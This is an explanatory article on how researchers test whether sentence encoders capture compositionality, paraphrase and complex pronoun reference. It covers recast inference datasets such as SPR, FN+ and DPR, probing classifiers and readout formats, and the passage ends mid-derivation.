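# Testing whether sentence encoders capture compositionality, paraphrase and complex anaphora

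## What sentence encoders are and what the tests ask of them

A sentence encoder is a trained model, or part of one, that maps a sentence to a list of numbers. Researchers call this list the sentence's vector, embedding or representation. The list is the same length however long the sentence is, so a computer can compare any two sentences by arithmetic. Much everyday software uses these vectors. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a current open model from Google and names the common uses of such vectors for text: information retrieval, scoring how similar two texts are, clustering, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant documents and gives them to a language model before it writes its answer.

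A vector that serves these purposes must keep some of the sentence's meaning, but a person cannot tell which parts by looking at several hundred decimal numbers. Since about 2016, researchers have built tests to find out. Different tests cover how words combine into the meaning of a sentence, whether two wordings mean the same thing, and what a pronoun refers to when grammar alone does not determine it.

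### From words to one vector

Encoders start from word vectors, which are lists of numbers learned from large amounts of text. Words used in similar ways get similar vectors. The simplest encoder, a bag-of-words model, averages the vectors of the words in the sentence, which discards word order.

Suppose each word is a vector of two numbers, with "the" as (1, 0), "dog" as (5, 1), "chased" as (0, 5) and "cat" as (3, 4). The five vectors in "the dog chased the cat" add up to (10, 10), and dividing by five gives an average of (2, 2). "The cat chased the dog" has the same average because it contains the same words. Order doesn't affect a sum, so the two averages would match for word vectors of any length and any values. No method can tell from (2, 2) alone which animal did the chasing.

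Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, gave a classifier the average of a Wikipedia sentence's word vectors, along with the vectors of two of its words, and trained it to predict which word came first. It was right 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The classifier most likely did better than chance by learning which words tend to come before others in English, because averaging discards the word order of the particular sentence.

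A recurrent network takes the words one at a time and computes each new state, a running vector, from the old state and the next word. A toy rule might halve the old state and add the new word vector. With the numbers above, "the dog chased the cat" then ends at about (4.19, 5.38) and "the cat chased the dog" at (5.94, 2.75), so word order now changes the result. Real recurrent networks learn their update rule in training. The two usual designs are the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the simpler GRU (gated recurrent unit). The sentence vector can be the last state, or it can pool all the states, for instance by taking the largest value at each vector position across the states (max pooling). Many encoders run one network forwards and another backwards and join the results.

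Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, process all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a sentence together. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes some information from other tokens into each token's vector. The last layer gives one vector per token, and most current encoders average these (mean pooling). This differs from averaging word vectors because the vector for "dog" has by then changed according to the words around it. Some models use the final token's vector instead. In *Compass-Embedding v4* (2026), an encoder for online shopping, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the developers append an end marker to the text and use its vector, the only one that can draw on the whole text. A single token's vector may not carry enough of the text's information, though. In *Causal2Vec* (2025), joining the end marker's vector to that of one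 added context token worked better than using the end marker's vector alone.

### What encoders learn from

An encoder's design settles what it could keep, and its training settles what it has reason to keep. Three encoders from the years before transformers took over come up again and again in the early tests:

- Skip-Thought: Kiros, Zhu and colleagues (2015), in *Skip-Thought Vectors*, trained a recurrent encoder on novels so that a second network could predict the previous and the next sentence from its vector.
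- InferSent: Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017), in *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a max-pooled two-way LSTM to classify sentence pairs as entailment, contradiction or neither.
- Translation encoders: these are the first half of a translation system, trained so that the second half can produce the sentence in another language. Poliak, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *On the Evaluation of Semantic Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation*, took theirs from systems translating English into Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and German.

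Nobody would build a search engine on these now. To describe how today's encoders learn, one needs the usual measure of how alike two vectors are, cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The two bag-of-words vectors for the dog and the cat have a cosine of exactly 1. The toy recurrent vectors have a cosine of 0.89, which would still count as "very similar" in many applications.

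Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?*, describe two routes to a modern encoder. Developers either train a model of the BERT type, which learns language by filling in masked words, or adapt a large language model that learned by predicting the next word. EmbeddingGemma 2 took the second route. Its developers started from a pre-trained Gemma 4 model, let every token draw on the words to its right as well as to its left, averaged the 512-number token vectors of the last layer, and mapped the average to a vector of 768 numbers. They then trained the model partly to imitate the vectors of a larger encoder, Gemini Embedding 2, and partly by contrastive training, which both routes share. In contrastive training each example has a query q, a text p⁺ that belongs with it, and a number of texts that do not. In its basic form the loss is

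−log [ exp(cos(q, p⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(q, p)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over the right text and the wrong ones, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply differences in cosine count. The loss falls as the query moves closer to its partner than to the others. Nothing in it mentions word order or pronouns. An encoder has reason to keep who chased whom only so far as some wrong text in the training data differs from the right one in just that respect.

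Much of what a 2026 sentence vector holds, however, comes from the underlying language model, and contrastive training is not the main source of the quality. Okada and colleagues gave one-billion-parameter models the same contrastive training and averaged their scores on English benchmark tasks. A masked-word model pre-trained from scratch on about 20 billion tokens scored 54.8, a next-word model with the same budget scored 52.9, and a next-word model already trained on about 10 trillion tokens scored 57.6.

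### Inference and the three phenomena

Most of the tests put their question as natural language inference, or NLI: given a first sentence, the text, does a second one, the hypothesis, follow from it? The standard is everyday reading and not logical proof. White, Rastogi and colleagues (2017), in *Inference is Everything*, use the established wording, by which the hypothesis counts as entailed if a person reading the text would typically infer that it is most likely true. From "A black dog is playing in water with a green toy" a reader infers "The dog has a toy", so the pair gets the label "entailed". All other pairs are "not entailed", whether the hypothesis contradicts the text or merely goes beyond it. (Some datasets, such as the one behind InferSent, keep those two cases apart.)

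The format suits many questions about meaning, because almost any fact about a sentence can become a hypothesis.

| What the pair tests | Text | Hypothesis | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compositionality | The mouse chased the cat. | The cat chased the mouse. | not entailed |
| Paraphrastic inference | So our work must continue. | So our labor must continue. | entailed |
| Complex anaphora | The bee landed on the flower because it wanted pollen. | The same sentence, with "the bee" in place of "it". | entailed |

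Compositionality is the systematic dependence of a sentence's meaning on its words and how they are combined. *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* (Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues, 2018) emphasizes that this dependence is systematic. A model that composes meaning correctly must understand even a sentence that runs against common patterns, such as one in which a mouse chases a cat, which a model that has only learned what cats and mice usually do will get wrong.

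Paraphrastic inference is judging whether a sentence still holds after part of it is reworded. Looking up synonyms is not enough, because a swap that works in one sentence can fail in another. "Work" and "labor" are interchangeable in the pair above, but not in "the painter's late work".

Complex anaphora covers pronouns whose referent cannot be determined from grammar alone. In the third pair, "it" could refer to the bee or the flower, since both are singular and neuter. Readers pick the bee because bees want pollen. If "wanted" is changed to "had", they pick the flower, even though the grammar is the same. In both cases they rely on knowledge about bees and flowers that the sentence does not supply.

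### Probes and baselines

To test what information sentence vectors contain, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property of sentences from their vectors while the encoder stays frozen. If the probe succeeds on sentences it has not seen, the vectors contained the information in a form that a small classifier could use. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its weaknesses. Poliak and colleagues applied probing to NLI by encoding text and hypothesis separately and training a classifier on the two vectors side by side.

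The resulting accuracy means little without a baseline for comparison. The usual choice is the majority baseline, the accuracy reached by always giving the most common label. In the three test sets that Poliak and colleagues took from White and colleagues, it is 50% for pronouns, 57% for paraphrase, and 65% for the properties of participants in an event, such as whether they acted on purpose. A probe that scores 65% has therefore learned something on the pronoun set but possibly nothing on the participant set.

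### Why general benchmarks were not enough

By 2016 researchers commonly judged sentence encoders in two ways. They trained a classifier on an encoder's vectors for a practical task, such as telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones or sorting questions by the kind of answer they call for, or they measured how closely the cosine between pairs of sentence vectors followed human ratings of similarity. Hill, Cho and Korhonen (2016), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Sentences from Unlabelled Data*, compared many encoders in both ways and found that the more complex ones tended to do better with a classifier and the shallow ones with cosines. In a comparison that Conneau, Kiela and colleagues published a year later, a classifier sorted questions with 92.2% accuracy using Skip-Thought vectors and 83.6% using simple combinations of word2vec word vectors. On a similarity test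 scored by cosine, however, the Skip-Thought vectors correlated with human ratings at only 0.29, against 0.65 for the word-vector combinations. These results make it hard to say which of the two holds more of a sentence's meaning.

The same comparison includes InferSent's network with random weights, which was fed ordinary pre-trained word vectors but had learned nothing about combining words. A classifier on its output reached 77.5% on film reviews and 83.4% on the inference part of SICK, a set of sentence pairs with human judgements. Training the network on inference pairs raised these figures to 79.9% and 86.3%, so most of the score on these classification tasks did not depend on that training. The gain was much larger on the cosine test, from 0.39 to 0.68.

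Rankings also depended on training details. Wieting, Bansal and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Universal Paraphrastic Sentence Embeddings*, found that word averaging vastly outperformed LSTMs on text unlike the training data. Wieting and Gimpel (2017), in *Revisiting Recurrent Networks for Paraphrastic Sentence Embeddings*, got the opposite result when they trained on whole sentences instead of phrases, averaged the LSTM's states and regularised it more heavily. The earlier scores therefore reflected the training method at least as much as the recurrent architecture.

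A good average can hide a bad failure. Skip-Thought's predictions of how related two SICK sentences are correlated at 0.86 with human ratings, close to the best systems of the time. But Kiros and colleagues printed one pair, "A person is performing tricks on a motorcycle" and "The performer is tricking a person on a motorcycle", that people rated 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5 and for which Skip-Thought predicted 4.4. The sentences share most of their words but describe different events, so the error is a failure of composition. The set had too few pairs of this kind for the failure to show in the overall correlation. A good score can also come from a shortcut. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, recall an earlier finding that merely checking for negation words gives good accuracy on SICK's inference questions.

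Adi and colleagues concluded that comparing encoders on such tasks was too coarse to show what kind of information a vector holds, and proposed testing one property at a time. They began with sentence length, word content and word order, which they acknowledged are surface properties. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues extended the approach to ten properties, including the tense of the main verb. To test meaning, Ettinger and colleagues generated sentences for tasks that could be solved only through composition, and White and colleagues converted existing human annotations into sets of NLI pairs, each testing one phenomenon.

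Poliak and colleagues then tested translation encoders on those sets, and they had a practical reason to expect the encoders to capture some of the phenomena. To translate "The parent fed the child because she was hungry" into Spanish, a system may have to choose between *la niña* and *el niño* for the child, and only a reader who knows that people feed hungry children can tell that "she" is the child. They cautioned that capturing such phenomena is "necessary but not necessarily sufficient" for a system that understands language.

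## How existing annotations are turned into inference questions

Recasting converts existing human annotations of sentence meaning into labelled text-hypothesis pairs. Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, traces the term, which is older than the method described here, to Oren Glickman's 2006 thesis about the first public inference challenges. The organisers of those challenges drew sentence pairs from tasks such as question answering and machine translation, and people then labelled each pair. White and colleagues removed the manual labelling step. If someone has already recorded that "it" in a sentence refers to the bee, a short program can write the hypothesis and fill in the label.

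Existing annotations were turned into inference questions to create test sets that were both large and focused on one kind of meaning. Earlier sets were only one or the other. Linguists in a European project wrote FraCaS by hand between 1993 and 1996. According to Poliak's survey, it has about 350 items in nine classes, including plurals, comparatives, ellipsis and anaphora. If a system fails one class, researchers can tell which kind of meaning it handles badly. But 350 items are too few to train a neural network, and paying experts to write several hundred thousand would have cost too much.

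For the Stanford Natural Language Inference set (SNLI), crowd workers read a photo caption without seeing the photo and wrote one sentence that followed from it, one that might or might not be true, and one that contradicted it. For a caption about a woman on the phone next to a dog, the set has "A woman is on the phone", "A woman is walking her dog" and "A woman is sleeping". This produced 569,033 pairs, enough to train large networks, but nobody recorded what a reader must know to judge each pair. A developer whose system scores 76% therefore cannot tell from that score whether to work on pronouns or on word meaning.

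### Proto-roles: from a rating to a sentence

Linguists traditionally give each participant in an event a role, such as agent for the one who acts and patient for the one acted upon. In 1991 David Dowty argued that these roles have no clear boundaries, and proposed describing participants by simple properties instead, such as whether they acted on purpose or whether the event changed them. These are the semantic proto-roles. In *Semantic Proto-Roles*, Reisinger, Rudinger and colleagues (2015) give three newspaper sentences with the verb "kill", in which the killers are an untrained woman who botched a job, an antibody and an assassin. A standard verb dictionary labels all three as agents. But when an annotator rated how likely it was that each chose to be involved, on a scale from 1 to 5, the woman got a 2, the antibody a 1 and the assassin a 5.

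Reisinger and colleagues collected such ratings for sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Annotators saw a sentence with a verb and one participant highlighted, and rated how likely each property was to hold, from 1 ("very unlikely") through 3 ("not enough information") to 5 ("very likely"). The researchers left out verbs that were negated, had a modal such as "might", or were in embedded clauses, because in "John didn't die" the negation reverses the answer about whether John changed. As a result, the recast pairs hardly test whether a model detects negation.

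The conversion takes three steps. The original sentence becomes the text. The program then turns the question into a statement by inserting the participant and the "-ing" form of the verb into a template. Finally, a rating of 4 or 5 becomes "entailed" and a rating of 1 to 3 becomes "not entailed", a cut-off that White and colleagues took over from Teichert, Poliak and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Proto-Role Labeling*. Applied to "The antibody then kills the cell", with the antibody highlighted, the procedure gives pairs like these:

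| Property | Rating | Hypothesis | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instigation | 5 | The antibody caused the killing to happen. | entailed |
| Physical existence | 5 | The antibody existed as a physical object. | entailed |
| Change of location | 3 | The antibody changes location during the killing. | not entailed |
| Volition | 1 | The antibody chose to be involved in the killing. | not entailed |

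The third row is no mistake, since the text leaves open whether the antibody moved.

All the ratings come from a single annotator, whom Reisinger and colleagues chose because their answers in a pilot agreed well with those of the other busy annotators. The average kappa was 0.576 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). In a later check, three researchers reached between 0.594 and 0.642 with the same annotator, and a colleague who spoke English as a second language reached 0.479. This is decent agreement for questions of this kind, but each SPR label still reflects one careful reader's conclusion, which may differ from the typical reader's conclusion that the definition of inference requires.

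The SPR set covers sixteen properties, although White and colleagues write of twelve before listing sixteen. Reisinger and colleagues printed twelve questions. The other four ask whether the participant was the location of the event, made physical contact, was of use in carrying it out, or changed because of it. Teichert and colleagues count 9,738 pairs of a verb and a participant in the annotated data. Twelve hypotheses for each pair would make 116,856 and sixteen would make 155,808. SPR has 154,607, which is close to the total for sixteen.

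After any rating below 3, the annotator could add that the question made no sense, as when it asks whether an abstract thing stood still. White and colleagues write that they filtered these answers out. But by the same sum, the set is only 1,201 pairs short of the maximum, less than 1%, and such answers were common. For example, the annotator found the question about changing possession applicable to only 432 of the 1,546 participants with the agent role. Most of the senseless questions are therefore probably still in the set, labeled "not entailed".

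### Paraphrase: swapping one word

FN+ began as an effort to expand FrameNet, a dictionary that groups words by the kind of situation, or "frame", they evoke. Linguists had built FrameNet by hand, so many common words were missing. To add more, Pavlick, Wolfe and colleagues (2015), in *FrameNet+*, replaced the frame-evoking word in FrameNet's example sentences with candidates from an automatically built paraphrase database. Three crowd workers rated each of the 188,061 resulting sentences from 1 to 5 for how well it kept the original meaning.

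The ratings depend on the sentence as well as the two words, as a test of paraphrastic inference requires. Workers accepted "free" as a replacement for "open" in a sentence about facilities open to public scrutiny (average rating 4.3) but rejected it in one about a museum open on Wednesday and Friday (1.6). Individual judgements were noisy, with an average correlation of 0.49 between two workers' ratings.

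To recast these ratings, White and colleagues used the original sentence as the text and the altered one as the hypothesis. For example, "So our work must continue" is paired with "So our labor must continue", which has an average rating of about 4 and is labelled "entailed". The slides for their talk also pair it with "So our occupation must continue", which was rated 1 and is labelled "not entailed". They labelled pairs above 3.0 as entailed and pairs below 2.5 as not entailed. They discarded those from 2.5 to 3.0, where some sentences were ungrammatical and the right label was often unclear. With three raters, averages move in steps of a third, so the only possible values in this band are 2.67 and 3.0. The slides give a simpler rule with no gap, but FN+ has 154,605 pairs, about 33,000 fewer than Pavlick and colleagues generated, which fits the paper's rule.

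A rating of how much meaning a replacement preserves can differ from a judgement of inference. Replacing "dog" with "animal" loses meaning, but "A dog barked" still entails "An animal barked". If a rater gives the replacement a low score for being vague, the pair is labelled "not entailed", even though most readers would call it entailed.

A bigger problem is that the automatic swaps sometimes break the grammar by putting a word where its part of speech does not fit, as in "i was per the berkeley main library when it hit", where "per" replaces an ordinary preposition of place. Some pairs are labelled "not entailed" because of such errors. In one, "Your support will help them go to work" becomes "Your support will allow them go to work", where the missing "to" is at least as jarring as the change of meaning. A model can label such a pair correctly by detecting that the hypothesis is ungrammatical,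 without comparing it with the text. Poliak concludes in the survey that this limits what the recast set can show about paraphrase.

### Pronouns: naming each candidate

The third source needed the least work, because people had written it as a test from the start. Rahman and Ng (2012), in *Resolving Complex Cases of Definite Pronouns*, collected cases of complex anaphora that the usual rules of thumb do not settle either. The sentences come in twins. Both begin with the same clause, which mentions two possible referents, and they differ in a second clause that contains the pronoun. (The Winograd schema, a well-known test of machine common sense, has the same design.)

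White and colleagues kept each sentence as a text and made two hypotheses by putting each candidate in the pronoun's place. The twins that start "The bee landed on the flower because" give four pairs:

| Text ends | Hypothesis ends | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| it wanted pollen | the bee wanted pollen | entailed |
| it wanted pollen | the flower wanted pollen | not entailed |
| it had pollen | the bee had pollen | not entailed |
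| it had pollen | the flower had pollen | entailed |

This arrangement closes off several shortcuts. Every text occurs once with each label, so the text alone gives nothing away. Naming the first candidate is right in one twin and wrong in the other. What remains is knowing that bees want pollen and flowers have it. (A model might still guess from the hypothesis alone that a flower is unlikely to want anything.)

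The dataset is small because somebody has to think up each pair of twin sentences. TensorFlow's *definite pronoun resolution*, a catalogue page for the original data, lists 1,322 training and 564 test sentences. Two hypotheses for each sentence would make 3,772 sentence-hypothesis pairs, but the recast set, DPR, has 3,661.

### Size and quality

Because a program wrote the pairs, White and colleagues had one annotator check 100 random pairs from each set, and 100 from SNLI for comparison. The annotator marked whether each label was right and whether each hypothesis was grammatical.

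| Set | Pairs | Entailed | Not entailed | Label correct | Hypothesis grammatical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPR | 154,607 | 34.80% | 65.20% | 94 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| FN+ | 154,605 | 43.45% | 56.55% | 85 of 100 | 77 of 100 |
| DPR | 3,661 | 49.99% | 50.01% | 98 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
| SNLI | 569,033 | 33.41% | 66.59% | 91 of 100 | 96 of 100 |

The samples are too small for the gap between SPR's 94 and SNLI's 91 to be meaningful. Two of the recast sets seem about as clean as the human-written SNLI, and FN+ seems worse. The true share of correct labels in FN+ is plausibly between 77% and 91%. If it is near 85%, a perfect reader would score only about 85%, because the other labels are wrong.

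White and colleagues print examples of errors from each conversion. The SPR template does not adjust pronouns, which produced "Me existed as a physical object". In DPR, inserting a whole candidate phrase produced "because the his waiter spoke Spanish". In one SPR example, a machine employs a certain computing technology, and the technology is labeled as not existing after the employing stopped. That problem comes as much from the template as from the rating, since the template creates a question few people would think to ask.

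### Do templates make the test too narrow?

White and colleagues expected the criticism that hypotheses made from templates are less varied than sentences people write freely. They replied that variety doesn't matter when the aim is to find out which kinds of meaning a model can handle, because the set only has to properly cover the kind being tested. They also argued that free writing has faults. SNLI's hypotheses are on average half as long as the captions, probably because workers paid by the task write as little as they can, and many entailed ones are just pieces of the caption. For example, "The kid is sliding down a tan plastic slide" became "The kid is sliding", and one worker copied a caption about a woman on a bike, leaving off only the full stop.

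The reply about SNLI is true but doesn't justify using templates. The other reply is better and holds for a set used only for testing, but it is weaker when a model also trains on the templates, because each template has its own most common label. In their study of translation encoders, Poliak and colleagues list how often the most common label occurs for each SPR property in the test set. The figures range from 55.2% for being of use in the event to 96.3% for being stationary. The sixteen properties occur equally often, so a program that recognised the template, ignored everything else and gave that template's most common label would score the average of the sixteen figures, 74.7%. That is almost ten points above the majority baseline of 65%. Researchers now routinely check for this problem by training a classifier on the hypotheses alone.

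Recasting has spread since 2017. Poliak and others soon applied it to thirteen more datasets, and language models can now write the hypotheses. In *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks*, Keinan and Tsarfaty (2026) made 173,460 Hebrew pairs from five existing datasets for question answering, summarising and paraphrase. They had a new reason for recasting. Most inference data in languages other than English is translated from English, and they wanted text written by Hebrew speakers. They used a language model, where White and colleagues would have used a template, to merge a question and its answer into a natural statement. For contradictions, they used rules to change a name, a number or an adjective, and another model to remove results that were ungrammatical or did not contradict the text. They dropped six rules, including the obvious one, negating the verb, because a classifier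 could spot the resulting contradictions from the hypothesis alone.

Although the Hebrew hypotheses were fluent, native speakers did not always agree with the automatic labels. Two speakers relabelled 315 of the test pairs, and one matched the automatic label on 83% of them and the other on 89%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 85% to 98% of labels that were correct in the sets of White and colleagues, because the Hebrew pairs have three possible labels instead of two, which makes agreement harder.

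### What a recurrent network learned from the three sets

White and colleagues then trained and tested a model on every combination of their three sets and SNLI. They used the best single neural network from the 2015 paper that introduced SNLI. It starts from pretrained 300-dimensional word vectors. One LSTM encodes the text as a 100-dimensional vector and another does the same for the hypothesis, each without access to the other sentence. A classifier with three 200-unit layers takes the two concatenated vectors and picks a label. They used 80% of each recast set for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. They also merged SNLI's "neutral" and "contradiction" labels into "not entailed".

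The whole network, including its two encoders, was trained together. The scores therefore measure what a small recurrent network could learn from each set. Finding out what was already present in the vectors of an encoder trained for some other purpose would instead require a probe on that encoder, kept frozen.

Each row gives the accuracies on one test set, in per cent. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the share of "not entailed" pairs in each whole set as a baseline.

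| Tested on | Trained on FN+ | Trained on SPR | Trained on DPR | Trained on SNLI | Always "not entailed" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FN+ | 80.5 | 65.8 | 19.2 | 62.0 | 56.6 |
| SPR | 60.0 | 80.6 | 65.2 | 57.6 | 65.2 |
| DPR | 49.5 | 50.7 | 49.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| SNLI | 62.0 | 52.3 | 65.7 | 85.3 | 66.6 |

White and colleagues concluded that complex anaphora was the hardest of the three phenomena for such models, followed by proto-roles and then paraphrase. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the network scored 80.5% on paraphrase (FN+), 80.6% on proto-roles (SPR) and 49.5% on pronouns, which is about chance. Paraphrase ranks as easier than proto-roles only when scores are compared with each dataset's baseline, which the network beat by 24 points on FN+ and 15 points on SPR.

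Both good scores are less impressive than they look. The SPR score is only six points higher than recognising the template would achieve. On FN+, the network scored within five points of what a perfect reader might get. This is suspicious for a small LSTM and suggests that it also learned some of the regularities in the faulty items.

The networks clearly failed on pronouns, but it is less clear why. DPR had about 2,900 training pairs, and each of the other two sets had more than forty times as many. The networks trained on the larger sets did no better on pronouns, but those sets were not made to teach pronoun resolution, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the task was too hard or the examples were too few. A system that Rahman and Ng built for the task, which ranked the two candidate antecedents, had already picked the right one 73.1% of the time in 2012.

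White and colleagues also took the table as a hint that pronoun problems are rare in SNLI, because the network trained on SNLI had the lowest score on DPR, 48.8%. But the four DPR scores differ by less than two points, and on a test set of a few hundred to a thousand pairs, guessing alone moves a score by three points or more either way. Their other evidence is much better: they read 100 random SNLI pairs and found none in which the label depended on working out what a pronoun referred to.

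They also broke down the SNLI-trained network's result on SPR by property. The network made the most errors on whether a participant changed state and few on whether it stayed still or changed hands. They suggest that changes of state do not show in patterns of words, whereas the other two properties are closely tied to the words used for the participant. The low error rates on those two could have a simpler explanation. In the SPR test set, 96.3% of the pairs about staying still have the same label, as do 93.9% of those about changing hands, compared with 65.2% for changes of state. A model that tended to answer "not entailed" would do well on the first two even if it knew nothing about either property.

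What the networks learned from one dataset hardly carried over to the others. Excluding tests on DPR, only two of the nine scores on a dataset the network wasn't trained on beat always answering "not entailed", and both were on FN+. The network trained on DPR scored 65.2% on SPR and 65.7% on SNLI, almost exactly what that constant answer would score, so it had probably learned to give that answer almost every time.

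Its 19.2% on FN+ is therefore very strange. Always predicting "not entailed" would score about 57% there, and always predicting "entailed" about 43%. To score only 19.2%, a model has to tell the two classes apart most of the time but label them the wrong way round. Reversing all its answers would bring it to 80.8%, slightly better than the network trained on some 124,000 FN+ pairs. A network that trained only on pronoun problems, and learned nothing from them, cannot have learned that much about paraphrase. The likely explanation is an error, such as swapped labels in that one run or a misprinted digit, though White and colleagues do not comment on the figure.

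Poliak and colleagues reprinted the 19.2% figure in 2018 beside their own results for translation encoders, whose classifiers scored between 46.8% and 55.9% when trained on DPR and tested on FN+. They found it surprising that these scores were so much higher, and suggested that a translation encoder might pick up on pronouns as a kind of paraphrase. But all four scores are below the 57% majority baseline, so without the odd 19.2% result they would need no explanation.

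## How an answer is read from a sentence vector

Unlike White and colleagues, researchers who test an existing encoder keep it frozen and train only a readout, the step that turns one or more vectors into an answer. Some readouts cannot answer certain sets of questions correctly, however good the vectors are. In those cases, a low score is not evidence against the encoder.

The usual starting point is a linear classifier. It multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and gives one answer if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. The toy recurrent encoder from earlier turned "the dog chased the cat" into (4.19, 5.38) and "the cat chased the dog" into (5.94, 2.75). With weights of −1 and 1 and a constant of 0, the totals are 1.19 and −3.19, so the classifier can identify which animal did the chasing in these two sentences. Only a test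 on new sentences can show whether the same weights work in general.

Training can be even simpler. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) looks for grammaticality in 25 language models with mass-mean probing, which subtracts the average vector of one class from that of the other and uses the resulting direction as the probe.

A non-linear classifier has at least one hidden layer between the vector and the answer. Each unit in that layer computes a weighted sum and applies a non-linear function to it, such as replacing negative values with zero. This lets the classifier detect patterns that no single weighted sum can. Belinkov reviews a disagreement over whether to use linear or non-linear classifiers. Some researchers prefer linear ones because a more powerful classifier may work out an answer that the model never uses. Others argue that only the most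 powerful classifier gives a good estimate of how much information the vector contains.

A sentence vector may contain information that a linear probe misses. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. All the networks learned the task perfectly, but for the GRUs and LSTMs, linear probes on the encoders' final states incorrectly predicted the numbers at some positions. The final states therefore contained the sequence, but in a form that a linear probe could not fully recover.

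### One vector and a fixed question

In the ten tasks of Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, the classifier's only input is one sentence vector. The sentences come from books and have 5 to 28 words. Each task has 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences, with equal numbers in each class. The table gives accuracies in per cent for a classifier with a hidden layer. The last two encoders are the same max-pooled bidirectional LSTM, one with random weights and the other trained on English-French translation.

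| Task: what the classifier must tell | Majority | Bag of words | Untrained LSTM | Translation LSTM | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length: which of six bands the sentence falls in | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 | 100 |
| Word content: which of 1,000 words it contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 | 100 |
| Tree depth: how many levels its grammatical tree has | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 | 84.0 |
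| Top constituents: which main phrases it consists of, in order | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 84.0 |
| Word swap: whether two neighbouring words have changed places | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 98.0 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 85.0 |
| Subject number: singular or plural | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 | 88.0 |
| Object number: singular or plural | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 | 86.5 |
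| Odd word: whether a random noun or verb replaces the original one | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 81.2 |
| Clause order: whether two joined clauses have changed places | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 85.0 |

An automatic parser supplied the labels for tense, number and tree structure, and the ceiling for these tasks is the share of 200 sentences that the parser got right. An encoder can exceed this ceiling if the classifier repeats the parser's mistakes.

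A good score on a task does not always require the ability that the task's name suggests. The bag-of-words model reaches 89.1% on the tense of the main verb, although it cannot identify which verb is the main one. It can score this well because the main verb has the sentence's most common tense in 95.2% of the test sentences. As expected, the model fails to detect swapped words, odd words and reversed clauses. But on odd words, the untrained network does as well as the one trained to translate, so the training added nothing that the classifier could use for that task.

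This readout suits questions that have the same possible answers for every sentence, such as tense. It doesn't suit the question of what "it" refers to, because the candidates change from sentence to sentence. Restricting the sentences can avoid this problem. Zhang and McCoy used the frame "the … will … the …", with 77 occupations as possible subjects and objects and five verbs, and trained separate linear probes for the subject, verb and object. The probes read all three with high accuracy from the vectors of three recent encoders, ModernBERT, EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3-Embedding. However, the subject is always the first noun in these sentences, so the probes may have detected word order rather than who did what.

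The ten tasks are still in use. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) uses linear probes to apply tasks from the set to successive layers of large language models.

### A vector and a query word

Adi and colleagues gave the classifier a sentence vector together with the vectors of one or two words, so that they could ask about particular words. The word order task uses two words. In their word content task, the classifier gets one word and must predict whether the sentence contains it. Because the question can differ from sentence to sentence, this format can also test whether a given noun is the agent of a given verb. Ettinger and colleagues later used it for their tests of composition.

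The drawback is that the query words carry information of their own. Adi and colleagues removed the sentence vector and had the classifier guess word order from the two words alone. For averaged vectors, accuracy fell only about three points from 70%, so the sentence vector had contributed little. For LSTM encoders trained to reproduce their input, the drop was large. The largest of these encoders, with 1,000-entry vectors, had reached 91% with the sentence vector included. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues objected to the extra word vectors as "polluting sentence-level evaluation", which was one reason they limited their own tasks to a single vector.

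In the word content task, a classifier could learn that some words usually get the answer "yes" and others "no". To prevent this, Adi and colleagues chose each absent word from the words whose answer was "yes" for some other sentence. The classifier then has to relate the word to the sentence, which a linear classifier cannot do, for reasons explained under the next readout. Adi and colleagues used a classifier with a hidden layer as wide as its input.

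### Two vectors side by side

Inference questions involve two sentences. The simplest readout encodes each one separately, puts the text's vector v and the hypothesis's vector u end to end, and trains a linear classifier on the result. Its score is

s(v, u) = a · v + b · u + c

where a and b are lists of weights and c is a constant. A positive score means "entailed". The text contributes one number, a · v, and the hypothesis another, b · u, and nothing in the formula lets one affect the other.

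Take the texts "The mouse chased the cat" and "The cat chased the mouse", with vectors v₁ and v₂, and the hypotheses "The mouse ran after the cat" and "The cat ran after the mouse", with vectors u₁ and u₂. Crossing them gives four pairs. The classifier should give a positive score to (v₁, u₁) and (v₂, u₂), and a negative score to (v₁, u₂) and (v₂, u₁). But

s(v₁, u₁) + s(v₂, u₂) = a · v₁ + a · v₂ + b · u₁ + b · u₂ + 2c = s(v₁, u₂) + s(v₂, u₁)

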